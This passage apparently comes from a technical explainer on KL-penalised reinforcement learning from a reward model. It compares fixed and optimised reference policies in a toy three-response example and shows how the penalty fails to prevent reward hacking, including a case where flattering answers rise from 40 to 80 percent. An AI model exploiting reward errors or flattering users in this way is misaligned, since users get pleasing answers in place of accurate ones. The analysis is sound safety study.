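An optimised default is derived from the reward, so it inherits the reward's errors. Suppose the three responses have the same proxy rewards, 0, 1 and 2, in every situation. The optimal policy under an optimised default always gives the top-scoring response, and it incurs no penalty at any λ because its behaviour never varies. If that response is flawed, the mean true reward is 0, compared with 0.389 under the fixed reference at λ = 1. In terms of the game, the agent has increased the opponent's penalty for attacking its favourite response, but the real error does not depend on that penalty.

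Repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy gradually has the same effect as lowering λ. Ten rounds at λ = 1 give the same result as one round at λ = 0.1, so they also reduce the true mean to 0.000.

With an optimised default, the penalty still protects against reward errors that differ between situations. If the default can depend on the prompt but not on the user, and the reward model overrates different responses for different users, then maximising reward makes the policy vary by user, which the penalty discourages. But if the reward model overrates the same flattering answer for everyone, the default also shifts towards that answer, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

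When the reward is right, a fixed reference lowers the policy's expected true reward. In the example at λ = 1, if the top-scoring response is worth 2, the policy's expected true reward is 0.811, while a policy that always gives that response gets the full 2. If the response might instead be worth 0, the fixed reference has the higher expected true reward only if the probability of the flaw is above 75 percent. If the flawed response would do serious harm, with a true reward of −10, that threshold drops to 13 percent. A fixed reference is therefore most useful when mistakes would do serious harm, the reward model is unreliable on unusual responses, and the reference model already gives good responses reasonably often.

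The penalty offers little protection when the reward is wrongly high for something the reference model already does. If 40 percent of the reference model's answers contain flattery and training raises the share to 80 percent, the divergence can be as low as 0.335 nats. At λ = 0.05, the penalty is then only 0.017 units of reward.
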